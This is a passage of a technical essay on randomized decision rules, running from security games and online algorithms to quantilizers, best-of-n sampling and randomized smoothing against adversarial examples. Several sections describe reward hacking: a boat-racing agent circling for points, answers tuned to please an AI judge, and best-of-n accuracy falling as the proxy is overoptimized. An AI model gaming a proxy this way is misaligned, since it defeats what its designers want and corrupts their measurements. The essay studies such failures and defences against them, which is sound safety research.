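| Oblivious | No, writes all the requests in advance | At the end, in the best possible way |
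| Adaptive online | Yes | One at a time, before seeing the algorithm's answer |
| Adaptive offline | Yes | At the end, in the best possible way |

A small game shows why the last column matters. Every night a courier leaves a bag in one of two lockers, and a thief then opens one. The courier pays $10 if the thief finds the bag and $1 otherwise. The thief's partner also stores a bag in one of the lockers each night, on the same terms. If the courier's routine is predictable, the thief opens the courier's locker and the partner uses the other one, so the courier pays $10 a night and the partner pays $1.

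Now suppose the courier tosses a coin. An oblivious thief has to list the lockers in advance, so the courier averages $5.50 and the partner, who has read the list, pays $1. An adaptive online thief sees where the courier's bag is, but the partner has to choose a locker without knowing where it is. Half the time both bags end up in the same locker, and the thief opens the other one to protect the partner. The courier again averages $5.50 and the partner $1. With an adaptive offline thief, the partner chooses after the thief has opened a locker, so the thief takes the courier's bag every night and the coin makes no difference.

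For the memory problem, Ben-David and colleagues report that randomness lowers the best ratio against an oblivious opponent from K to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, or from 100 to about 5.2 when K is 100. Randomness helps because the oblivious opponent doesn't know which page is missing, but an adaptive opponent sees which page the algorithm throws out. Against an adaptive online opponent, an algorithm that throws out pages at random has a ratio of K, which is no better than the deterministic limit.

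### No advantage against the strongest opponent

The main theorem is that if some randomized algorithm has a competitive ratio of c against every adaptive offline opponent, then some deterministic algorithm also has a ratio of c.

The proof treats the problem as a board game between a requester and an answerer, which the requester wins if the answerer's cost ever exceeds the promised bound. If the requester had a strategy that won whatever the answers were, that strategy would beat every deterministic algorithm. A randomized algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones, so its cost would exceed the bound on every draw and therefore on average. But the proof assumes that the randomized algorithm keeps to the bound, so the requester has no such strategy.

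The answerer can therefore always avoid losing. From any position where the requester can't force a win, every request must have at least one safe answer, meaning one that leads to another such position. Otherwise the requester could make a request with no safe answer and win whatever the reply. The deterministic algorithm gives a safe answer each time. The argument works only if the set of possible answers is finite, because this limits how long the requester takes to force a win.

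The theorem proves only that this algorithm exists. Finding the safe answers may be impossible in practice or even in principle. Ben-David and colleagues cite a game in which a computable randomized algorithm has a ratio of 1, while no computable deterministic algorithm has any finite ratio. For weaker opponents, they also prove that if a randomized algorithm has a ratio of c against adaptive online opponents and some algorithm has a ratio of d against oblivious ones, then a deterministic algorithm with a ratio of c × d exists.

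This is consistent with the result for the guard, because the attacker there has to choose a target before seeing where the guard is today, while an adaptive opponent sees each of the algorithm's answers before making the next request. Also, if the defender makes a fresh draw each morning, the attacker learns nothing about today's position from a complete record of past ones, whereas in the memory problem past draws determine which pages are missing now.

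### Attackers who make mistakes

Real attackers don't always choose the best target. The guarantee of 0.75 still holds against an attacker who chooses badly, but the defender may be able to do better. If an attacker always goes for the more valuable target, keeping the guard there concedes nothing, while the 75% plan concedes 0.75. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) criticizes equilibrium strategies in general for ignoring what a player has learned about an opponent.

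One response is to model the attacker's mistakes. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes the quantal response model, in which attackers choose better targets more often but not always. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing a target is proportional to e^(λu), where u is the target's expected value to the attacker and λ measures how rational the attacker is. With λ = 1, the defender in our example does best by guarding the first target about 88% of the time, and concedes 0.69 on average. But an attacker who stops making mistakes can then get 0.88 by attacking the second target.

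Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, tested this approach on people recruited online and on security intelligence experts. The experts were more rational than the online recruits, but a defence based on a model of human choices still did better against them than one that assumed perfect rationality. It also did somewhat better than MATCH, which limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker doesn't make the best choice, rather than modelling what the attacker will choose.

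Another approach starts with a safe mixed strategy and departs from it to try to profit from a weak opponent, but only in ways that preserve the original strategy's worst-case guarantee. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2023) develops algorithms that do this in simplified forms of poker.

These replies mostly change the probabilities rather than remove the need for them. A fixed choice is best against an attacker whose behaviour never changes, as the averaging argument implies, but even an attacker who isn't perfectly rational can notice that the guard never moves and adapt.

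### Guessed payoffs

The defender also has to guess what the targets are worth, and a bad guess can make randomizing worse than a fixed choice. If the first target is actually worth 6 instead of 3, the 75% plan concedes 6 × 1/4 = 1.5, while always guarding the first target concedes only 1. The plan does worse than this fixed choice whenever the first target is worth more than 4.

A defender who isn't sure whether the value is 3 or 6 can plan for 6. Solving 6(1 − p) = p gives p = 6/7, which keeps the average loss to at most 0.86 in either case. This cautious mixed strategy still beats the best fixed choice, but the defender has to know roughly how wrong the guess might be.

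A result from Korzhyk and colleagues also reduces the guesswork. In their security games where the attacker can't observe the defender's strategy, the defender's equilibrium strategies depend only on how much the attacker values each target, even if the defender values the targets differently. The defender could also assign probabilities to several types of attacker, but the known exact methods handle only small games.

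### People who don't follow the draw

The last objection is that people and institutions may not randomize properly. Suppose a supervisor keeps the overall proportions right, with the guard at the first target on 75% of days, but never assigns the second target two days in a row because the guards dislike it. After a day at the second target, the guard is certain to be at the first, so the attacker attacks the second and gets 1. After a day at the first target, the guard has to be at the second with probability 1/3 to keep the proportions right, so the attacker attacks the first and gets an average of 3 × 1/3 = 1. The average loss is therefore 1 every day, and the supervisor's habit has removed the whole benefit of randomizing.

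The defender also has no strong reason to follow the random draw on any particular day, because both positions give the same average loss against an attacker who plays optimally. Harsanyi's purification theorem is one answer to this problem. In it, small private differences between players replace deliberate draws.

Letting a machine make the random choices is more practical, as the police at Los Angeles airport did with software that scheduled their checkpoints. This works only if people accept the results. If the supervisor uses a computer but redraws whenever the guard would get the second target twice in a row, an attacker who has noticed the pattern can raise the average loss from 0.75 to 0.80.

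## The case for random choice as a limit on a flawed optimizer

The guard's random draw hides a position from an attacker. Randomness can also protect people from an agent that works for them, if the goal they gave it is slightly wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to win races but rewarded it for the game's score. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over. This earned about 20% more than a winning strategy, but the agent lost every race.

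The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. A proxy can be right about almost every action and still mislead a maximizer, an agent that always takes the action with the highest score. Suppose 999 actions are worth between 0 and 10 and the proxy scores them correctly, but one action is worth −1,000 and the proxy scores it at 11. The more actions an agent compares, the more likely it is to choose the bad one. An agent that picks at random chooses it 0.1% of the time, an agent that takes the best of ten random actions chooses it 1% of the time, and an agent that compares all 1,000 chooses it every time.

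Smaller errors cause a milder version of the same effect. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the highest-scoring action is often one whose score is too high. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example from a production system, where a prompt change raised the share of explanations that an AI judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at finding defects.

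### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a way to use the proxy without trusting it completely. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the proposal, describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. A quantilizer needs a base distribution D, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a human worker, would take each action. It also needs a proxy U and a number q between 0 and 1. It then chooses as follows:

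1. Rank all the actions by U, best first.
2. Go down the list, adding up the actions' probabilities under D, and stop when the total reaches q.
3. Discard everything below that point.
4. Draw one of the remaining actions, with each probability divided by q so that they add up to 1.

If an action falls across the cutoff, only part of its probability counts. Suppose q is 0.1 and the three possible actions, from best to worst, have base probabilities of 5%, 10% and 85%. The quantilizer takes the first and second actions half the time each and never takes the third. With q = 1 it copies the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the actions the trusted source might take.

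Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Dividing by q is the most that the procedure can do to raise a probability, so for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

This is a probability-ratio bound, a promise that nothing becomes more than a fixed factor likelier than under a reference distribution. Now let C(a) be the harm that action a does and that the proxy leaves out. Nobody needs to know C, but it must never be negative. Multiplying both sides by C(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

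Σ Q(a)·C(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)·C(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the trusted source's. So a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the source it draws from, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times as much. U doesn't appear in the proof, so the bound holds however bad the proxy is.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally likely actions, and one of them does $1 million of damage. The proxy ranks it first.

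| Agent | Chance of the harmful action | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from the base distribution | 0.01% | $100 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1% | $10,000 |
| Maximizer | 100% | $1,000,000 |

The quantilizer draws from the top 100 actions, so it takes the harmful one with probability 0.01. That is exactly 100 times the base rate, so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. If there were 100 harmful actions and they filled the top 100 places, the quantilizer would always do harm. The trusted source would do harm 1% of the time, so the bound would still hold, but it would be useless because it would only limit the probability of harm to 100%. A designer therefore has to choose a q much larger than the share of harmful actions in the base distribution.

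### An adversary who chooses the costs

Taylor also proved that no agent with the same guarantee can do better on the proxy. The proof uses a game between the agent and an adversary who knows the agent's probabilities but not which action it will draw. The adversary can make any actions harmful, as long as the trusted source's expected cost is a fixed amount k.

Suppose an agent takes each action a with probability S(a). The adversary looks for the action a* whose probability has grown the most compared with the base distribution, and puts all the harm there. To keep the trusted source's expected cost at k, the cost of a* must be k/D(a*). The agent's expected cost is then

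S(a*) × k/D(a*) = k × S(a*)/D(a*)

So an agent is guaranteed to do at most 1/q times as much harm as its source only if it never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as its source does. Within that limit, a quantilizer gets the highest average proxy score. It gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the limit allows, then the second highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

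A deterministic rule usually can't give this guarantee. An agent that always took the 50th action on the list would avoid the harmful one in the example above, but it would also make the 50th action 10,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the adversary would make that action the harmful one instead.

The result also assumes no limit on how bad an action can be. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers cases where hidden losses can't exceed a known amount but hidden benefits can be as large as you like. A quantilizer then gives a worse guarantee than either maximizing or copying the source exactly, because the adversary can put all the hidden benefits on actions the quantilizer has discarded.

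### What a Bayesian would do

Someone who has a probability for every possible pattern of harm doesn't need to assume this adversary. They would calculate each action's expected harm, subtract it from the proxy score and take the action with the highest result. By the averaging argument, no random draw can do better on average, given their own probabilities.

Suppose they believe that exactly one of the 10,000 actions is harmful and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each action then has an expected cost of $100, so the ranking stays the same and they take the top action. If they instead find the top score suspicious and think the top action has a 50% chance of being the harmful one, its expected cost is $500,000, compared with about $50 for each of the others. They then take the second action unless the top one is worth at least about $500,000 more.

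Everitt and colleagues agree that randomness would achieve nothing if the errors were placed at random in the environment. They reply that in known failures, like the boat race, the agent's search for high scores leads it to the errors, so no enemy has to put them there. I think a Bayesian could also build this into their probabilities by trusting higher scores less, but they would need to know how much less.

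Everitt and colleagues prove how badly optimizing a flawed reward can go. In their model, an agent moves between places that each give a reward between 0 and 1, and in a few places the reward it observes is corrupt. They measure regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets per step, on average, than one that knows the truth. If any reward might be corrupt in any way, no agent can guarantee regret below half the worst possible. They therefore assume that only a few places are corrupt, that high rewards are common, and that the agent can stay wherever it likes. Even then, a Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence can settle permanently in a corrupt place. With 2,000 places, two of them corrupt, its worst-case regret is 0.9995.

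Their quantilizer visits every place, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. Let s be the share of places that are corrupt. At worst, every corrupt place is on the list and is really worth nothing. Since high rewards are common, the list covers at least a share 1 − δ of all places, so the agent picks a corrupt one with probability at most s/(1 − δ). Its average true reward is then at least

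δ × (1 − s/(1 − δ))

The best choice of δ is 1 − √s, which gives (1 − √s)². If 0.1% of places are corrupt, this is 0.94, so the regret is at most about 0.06.

The comparison is between worst cases. The Bayesian agent's plan is still the best on average according to the agent's own probabilities. But the quantilizer requires only an upper limit on the number of corrupt places, which is easier to supply than a probability for every way rewards could go wrong.

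More data can remove the need for random choice. Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that can learn the reward in a place without being there, for example by asking a supervisor in another room. If at most two places corrupt the information the agent receives, and it can check each reward from five places, a majority vote always gives the true reward, which the agent can then maximize safely.

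### Experiments with quantilizers

Everitt and colleagues tested their quantilizer on a grid of 25 tiles. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, one corrupt tile appeared to give 1 but gave 0, and the other tiles gave 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard method that mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value. Its softmax version chooses at random but is more likely to choose actions with higher estimates.

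| Agent | One goal tile | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.77 |

The formula gives δ = 0.8 for this grid, but with one goal tile that setting did little better than softmax. The theorem assumes that high rewards are common, so it doesn't apply here, where most tiles gave 0.1. Results also varied a lot between runs, since a quantilizer that picks the corrupt tile stays there.

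Softmax did badly even though it is random too. Suppose a corridor has 100 doors, 99 of which lead to the same corrupt room and one to a good room. An agent that picks a door at random nearly always enters the corrupt room, while an agent that picks a room at random enters it half the time. A designer therefore has to decide which set of options the agent picks from, as well as how random the choice should be.

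Carey tried quantilizers on harder tasks with human demonstrations. In Mountain Car, a car has to build up speed between two hills to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, which did not penalize an unwanted trick, trapping the ball between two bumpers. For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the proxy, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and an agent trained to maximize the proxy.

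The maximizers exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the Hopper robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Every quantilizer did better than the maximizers, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gave a guarantee only in Video Pinball.

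The Hopper result is also weak evidence for random choice. The robot's controller used the average of the network's predictions for each joint instead of drawing its movements at random. The improvement therefore came from imitating the best 1% of the demonstrations and didn't require a randomized controller.

### Softened optimization in language models

Developers of language models already use methods that resemble quantilizing. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to a question, and the user gets the one that a reward model scores highest. The reward model is a second model trained to predict how good people would find an answer. The user can get a particular answer only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. In the example with 10,000 actions, best-of-100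 chooses the harmful one 0.995% of the time.

A second approach trains the model to score well but penalizes it for drifting away from a reference model. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, the average of log(new probability/old probability) over the new model's answers. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces the raw score with the answer's rank among the reference model's answers. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the ideal trained model gives only the top 23% of answers a higher probability than the reference model does. With weights of 0.01 and 0.001, the figures are 5% and 1%.

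With ranks as rewards, the formula for the ideal model also implies that no answer becomes more than about 1/β times likelier, where β is the penalty weight. This makes it possible to compare all three methods at the same limit of 100, assuming a large number of possible answers and no ties:

| Method | Average percentile of the chosen answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 99.5 | 4.61 |
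| Best-of-100 | 99.0 | 3.62 |
| Rank reward, β = 0.01 | 99.0 | 3.61 |

The quantilizer gets the highest score for a given limit on the probability ratio, as Taylor's quantilizer theorem guarantees, but on average it moves further from the base distribution.

A limit on average drift alone gives much weaker protection. Suppose the reference model gives a catastrophic answer with probability one in a trillion, and the new model gives it 1% of the time but otherwise behaves as before. That answer is now ten billion times more likely, yet the KL divergence is only 0.22. Picking the better of two samples has a similar KL divergence, 0.19, but at most doubles the chance of any answer. Wahi also argues that distance from the reference model can't by itself rank methods by how vulnerable they are. A small move towards an answer that the proxy overrates can do more harm than a large move in a direction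 where the proxy is accurate.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured how the accuracy of best-of-n changes as n grows, using a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% but fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. On a harder set of reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Khalaf and colleagues prove that under common conditions, the true quality of the chosen answer either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses exactly once. Their method for finding the turning point requires some answers whose true quality is known.

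Yu and colleagues keep the large n and correct the score instead. They train a small network to predict some of the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Large prediction errors suggest that an answer is unusual, so the researchers subtract a penalty for these errors from the answer's score. With 512 samples, this gave 81.1% on GSM8K, better than the uncorrected method's best result. On the harder set, it gave 11.0%, while choosing by the penalty alone gave 22.1%.

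This supports Jaynes's side of the argument, because the improvement came from a better deterministic scoring rule. But the method's only theoretical guarantee is for a simplified linear model, and the penalty would miss an answer that looks typical but that the reward model scores too highly. The two approaches also work together, because the corrected method still chooses among 512 samples. Even when the penalty fails, no answer can be more than 512 times as likely as it was under the original model.

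### The base distribution may be unsafe

Every guarantee so far is relative to the base distribution. If human workers cause a disaster once in 1,000 tasks, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause one in 10. A model that imitates humans may also have learned from fiction and from people it shouldn't imitate.

A designer can choose the source carefully and test it, but testing for rare disasters takes a lot of data. Suppose 10,000 demonstrations contain no disasters. The true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. Multiplying that rate by 100 means the chance of disaster per decision could be as high as 3%. To reduce that chance to one in a million with the same q, the designer would need evidence that the source causes disasters less than once in 100 million tasks.

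A good base distribution makes some strange plans unlikely. MIRI points out that an agent that accepts any plan above a certain score might build a maximizer to do the job. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if such plans are very rare in its base distribution. This protection doesn't extend to long sequences of choices, because the factor 1/q can multiply at each step.

### Ordinary acts may have large effects

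Harm unrelated to the proxy can also make the bound useless. Suppose that, through long chains of events, half of all ordinary actions eventually do $1 million of good and the other half do $1 million of damage. The trusted source breaks even on average. But the bound is based only on the damage, which averages $500,000 per action. For q = 0.01, it therefore guarantees only that the quantilizer will do no more than $50 million of damage on average, even though no single action could do more than $1 million.

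A natural reply is that remote effects probably have little to do with the proxy's ranking. If so, the top 1% of actions contain the same mixture of good and bad effects as the rest, and these effects also cancel out on average for the quantilizer. This is plausible for accidents of timing, but it is an assumption about the world, which the original bound didn't require. Carey proves that without such an assumption, when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only an exact copy of the source has any guarantee. According to MIRI, Taylor suggests requiring low impact only within a restricted domain.

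### The limit also applies to good ideas

A quantilizer treats a brilliant action the same as a disastrous one if both are rare and score highly. If one human attempt in 100,000 would find a cure for a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in 1,000 attempts. Yu and colleagues likewise call an earlier method that limits drift from the reference model too conservative, because it penalizes all unusual answers equally, including better ones.

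A designer who cannot tell good surprises from bad ones has to treat them equally to get the guarantee. If people can check proposals before anyone acts on them, they can ask for thousands and keep the best, but someone has to recognize the harmful ones. A designer who knows something about which surprises are dangerous should include that knowledge in the score, as Yu and colleagues do.

Training a quantilizer is also a practical obstacle. A contributor to a proposal for risk-averse AI called it an open problem in a reply to a reader of the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization. For single written answers, training may not be necessary. A developer can sample 10,000 answers to estimate the score that only 1% of them exceed, then draw new answers until one passes. With this cutoff, q is 0.01 and the second step takes 100 draws on average. This method is much harder to use for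 an agent whose actions unfold over weeks, because sampling its complete plans would take too much computation.

### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with a short output?

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is equivalent to a maximizer that can output only a few bits. If so, using a quantilizer is no safer than containing a dangerous AI by restricting its communication, an old proposal that many researchers consider inadequate.

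The argument replaces the quantilizer's random draws with pseudorandom ones. A fixed program generates a long list of actions that looks like a sample from the base distribution, so about one in 100 entries will be in the top 1%. A maximizer can then specify a good action by its number on the list instead of describing it in full. With 459 entries, we can be 99% sure that the list includes at least one action from the top 1%, and nine bits are enough to number them all.

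This claim is correct about performance. We can use the example with 10,000 actions to compare safety. A maximizer that chooses the best of 459 entries takes the harmful action whenever its list contains it, which happens for about 4.5% of lists. A quantilizer takes it 1% of the time. The critics are therefore right that the two are similar, to within a small factor.

But a maximizer that can only choose from a list of ordinary human actions is also fairly safe. Nine bits are dangerous if they can encode a new plan, or if the list contains short programs that could do anything. In those cases a quantilizer drawing from the same list would also be dangerous, so the criticism is about the base distribution.

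The pseudorandom list changes what the guarantee means. With fresh draws, each decision has a small chance of going wrong. With a fixed list and the same decision every time, 4.5% of lists always lead to the harmful action and the rest never do. If an adversary can read the list before placing the harm, they can put it on the entry that the maximizer will choose, and the agent will take it every time.

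## The case for certificates obtained by averaging over noise

A quantilizer acts on a single random draw, so its guarantee is about the probability of a bad draw. Researchers who study image classifiers instead average over so many draws that the answer hardly depends on any one of them, and then prove something about the average.

An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. New attacks have broken many defences that seemed to stop earlier ones.

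Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against every attack of a limited size, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the picture, and add a separate random number to every pixel value in every copy. The numbers come from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Let an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, label each copy.
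3. Return the most common label.
4. Use the label's share of the copies to calculate a radius, a distance within which no change to the picture can alter the answer.

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. An attacker with a budget of 1 can turn one black pixel white or change 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness steps each.

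### The radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the formula that most later work uses. Let pA be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a fraction p of the area under the standard normal curve to its left. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

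The formula works because the noisy copies of two similar pictures are hard to tell apart. The copies of a picture form a cloud of points centred on it. When the attacker changes the picture slightly, the whole cloud moves, but most of it still overlaps the old one. If the base classifier labelled 90% of the old cloud "cat", we want to know how far this share can fall in the new cloud.

Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible base classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If 90% of the cloud of noisy copies is on the "cat" side, the boundary is 1.28σ from the centre. Moving the cloud a distance r towards the boundary leaves a share Φ(1.28 − r/σ) on the "cat" side, where Φ(z) is the area under the bell curve below z. With σ = 0.5, this share is 75% at a distance of 0.3 and 50% at 0.64, which is the certified radius. Any other base classifier that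 starts at 90% "cat" keeps at least as large a share at each distance.

The proof assumes nothing else about the base classifier, so it applies to neural networks of any size. It also shows that pA and pB alone aren't enough to guarantee a larger radius. But the certificate doesn't guarantee that the label is correct, since a classifier that labels every picture "cat" has an infinite radius even on pictures of other things.

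### Where chance comes in

For a given picture, pA is a fixed number, just as the share of voters who support a candidate is fixed before a pollster calls anyone. The ideal smoothed classifier returns the label with the highest probability, so it is deterministic. Its certificate covers every change within the radius.

The procedure is random only because nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on pA. They choose the bound so that it is too high in at most 0.1% of runs, and they use 1 minus the bound for pB. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains and gives no answer.

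The resulting certificate has a confidence level of 99.9%. This means that at most one run in 1,000, on average, produces a radius that is too large, not that an attack has a 0.1% chance of success. Someone who certifies 10,000 pictures should therefore allow for about 10 false certificates.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, a finite sample can't show that pA is exactly 1. With σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, the largest possible radius is:

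| Noisy copies | Largest radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

Predicting a label without a radius needs fewer copies. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, while a certificate took 110 seconds. The system abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain often by altering a picture until the top two labels are almost tied. The certificate guarantees that the ideal classifier's answer won't change within the radius, but it doesn't guarantee that the real system will answer.

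The shares in the formula must be calculated over all the noisy copies, including any that the system discards. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, consider systems that discard some copies, for example those on which the base classifier is unsure. Suppose a system keeps one copy in ten, and 90% of those get the same label. Putting 0.9 and 0.1 into the formula gives 0.64 again, but this radius is not valid because the attacker's change can also affect which copies are kept. Counting all the copies gives shares of 0.09 and 0.01 and a radius of only 0.25. Khilji and colleagues tested a published filter and found pictures whose label changed within the radius calculated from the kept copies alone.

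### Deterministic versions

For some kinds of attack, the set of possible noisy copies is small enough to check every one. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this for attacks that replace one square patch of a picture, as a sticker on a road sign would. The base classifier labels the picture using only a narrow vertical band of it. This is repeated for every possible position of the band, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

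A picture 32 pixels wide has 32 such bands, counting those that wrap around the edge. If the bands are 4 pixels wide, a patch 5 pixels wide touches 8 of them, so the attacker can change at most 8 votes. If 25 bands vote for "ship" and 7 for "truck", "ship" still wins by at least 17 to 15. This certificate is exact because the method counts every vote instead of estimating each label's share of the votes.

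On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the method certified 57.6% of pictures against 5 × 5 patches, compared with 30.3% for the earlier certified defence. On ImageNet, it certified only 13.9% against patches of 42 × 42 pixels, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 44.6%. An uncertified defence had 71% accuracy on unaltered pictures but only 14% under attack. The deterministic method also needs one evaluation for every band, and *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes this as computationally demanding. A later version built on a different kind of network needs less computation.

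The same two researchers then removed the sampling for attacks that change any number of pixels, as long as the changes add up to no more than a fixed total. Adding noise to the pixels wouldn't have worked, so *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) used random thresholds. Each pixel gets a threshold between 0 and some maximum T, which is at least 1. If the threshold is below 1, it splits the brightness range, which runs from 0 to 1, into two parts, and the pixel takes the middle value of the part it falls in. If the threshold is above 1, the pixel becomes mid-grey.

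An altered picture gives a different copy only if some threshold falls between a pixel's old value and its new one. This happens with probability c/T for a pixel that changes by c. The probability that the two copies differ is at most the sum of these probabilities over all pixels, which is (total change)/T. If T is 12 and the total change is 1.2, no label's share can move by more than 10 percentage points, so a label that leads by more than 20 points stays in the lead.

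Adding up the probabilities is valid even if the thresholds depend on each other, so one random number can shift all the thresholds together, each from its own fixed starting point. Image files have only 256 brightness levels, so this number has few possible values (about 3,100 at the highest noise level tested), and the classifier can try them all. Doing so took 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 13.44 seconds for the earlier method with 100,000 random copies. For a total change of 4, the new method certified 36% of pictures, up from 27%. A pseudorandom generator supplies the starting points, but the proof holds for any choice of them, so a bad generator could make the classifier less accurate without invalidating its certificates.

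This shortcut doesn't work with Gaussian noise. If the base classifier compares the brightness of two pixels, adding the same random number to both doesn't change the comparison, so the noise gives no protection. Levine and Feizi left open whether their approach extends to other measures of distance, including the one Cohen and colleagues use.

### Fixing the noise in advance

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general method. The designer draws t sets of random bits once, stores them and uses them for every picture. The classifier makes one prediction with each set and returns the majority answer, so the same picture always gets the same label. This also stops an attacker from resubmitting a picture in the hope of a luckier draw.

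To see why this works, suppose the original randomized classifier is wrong with probability at most 1/2 − η on every altered version of a picture that the attacker could submit. For any one version, the chance that most of the t stored draws are wrong is at most e^(−2η²t). The chance that this happens for at least one of N versions is at most N times as large. So t only has to grow with the logarithm of N, and the theorem sets it at

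t = (100/η²) × log(N/δ)

With probability at least 1 − δ over the stored draws, the fixed classifier resists every allowed change on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the pictures that the original classifier classified with margin η.

The logarithm can still be large. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker who can move each one by up to 8 brightness steps can produce up to 17^3072 altered versions. For η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the theorem requires about 87 million stored draws. Its constant is larger than necessary, and the bound in the previous paragraph requires only about 440,000 draws, but that is still more than the 100,000 copies in Cohen and colleagues' certificates.

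The guarantee holds even if the attacker has read the stored draws, because it covers every altered version at once. But the designer can't easily check whether the draws were unlucky, and the guarantee is about the share of pictures that are safe, not any particular picture. For certificates, Ahmadi and colleagues take the median of the radii from the stored draws. If the original procedure usually estimates the radius to within, say, 5%, the median is also within 5% for nearly all pictures.

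One test of the idea used CIFAR-10 and a defence that puts random filters into a neural network. Under a standard attack, a vote among 11 networks with fixed filters was right on 63.0% of pictures, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh draws of the filters. But each of the 11 networks had been trained with its own filters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the draws.

### Certificates without noise

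Other researchers build networks whose scores can't change much when the picture changes slightly. If each score changes by at most K times the distance the picture moves, the top label stays the same as long as its score leads by more than 2K times that distance. This gives an exact certificate from a single evaluation, but for most networks the provable value of K is so large that the certified radius is tiny. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes networks that keep K at 1, trained with up to two billion parameters.

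Their best network certified 22.4% of ImageNet pictures at a distance of 1 and classified 41.0% of unaltered pictures correctly. Seven years earlier, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier had certified 37% and classified 57% correctly with a much smaller network. So a deterministic system can give this kind of guarantee without the 0.1% chance of error, but so far it certifies fewer pictures at this distance.

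### Accuracy and dimension

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognize. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show the tradeoff:

| Distance | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct and certified | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
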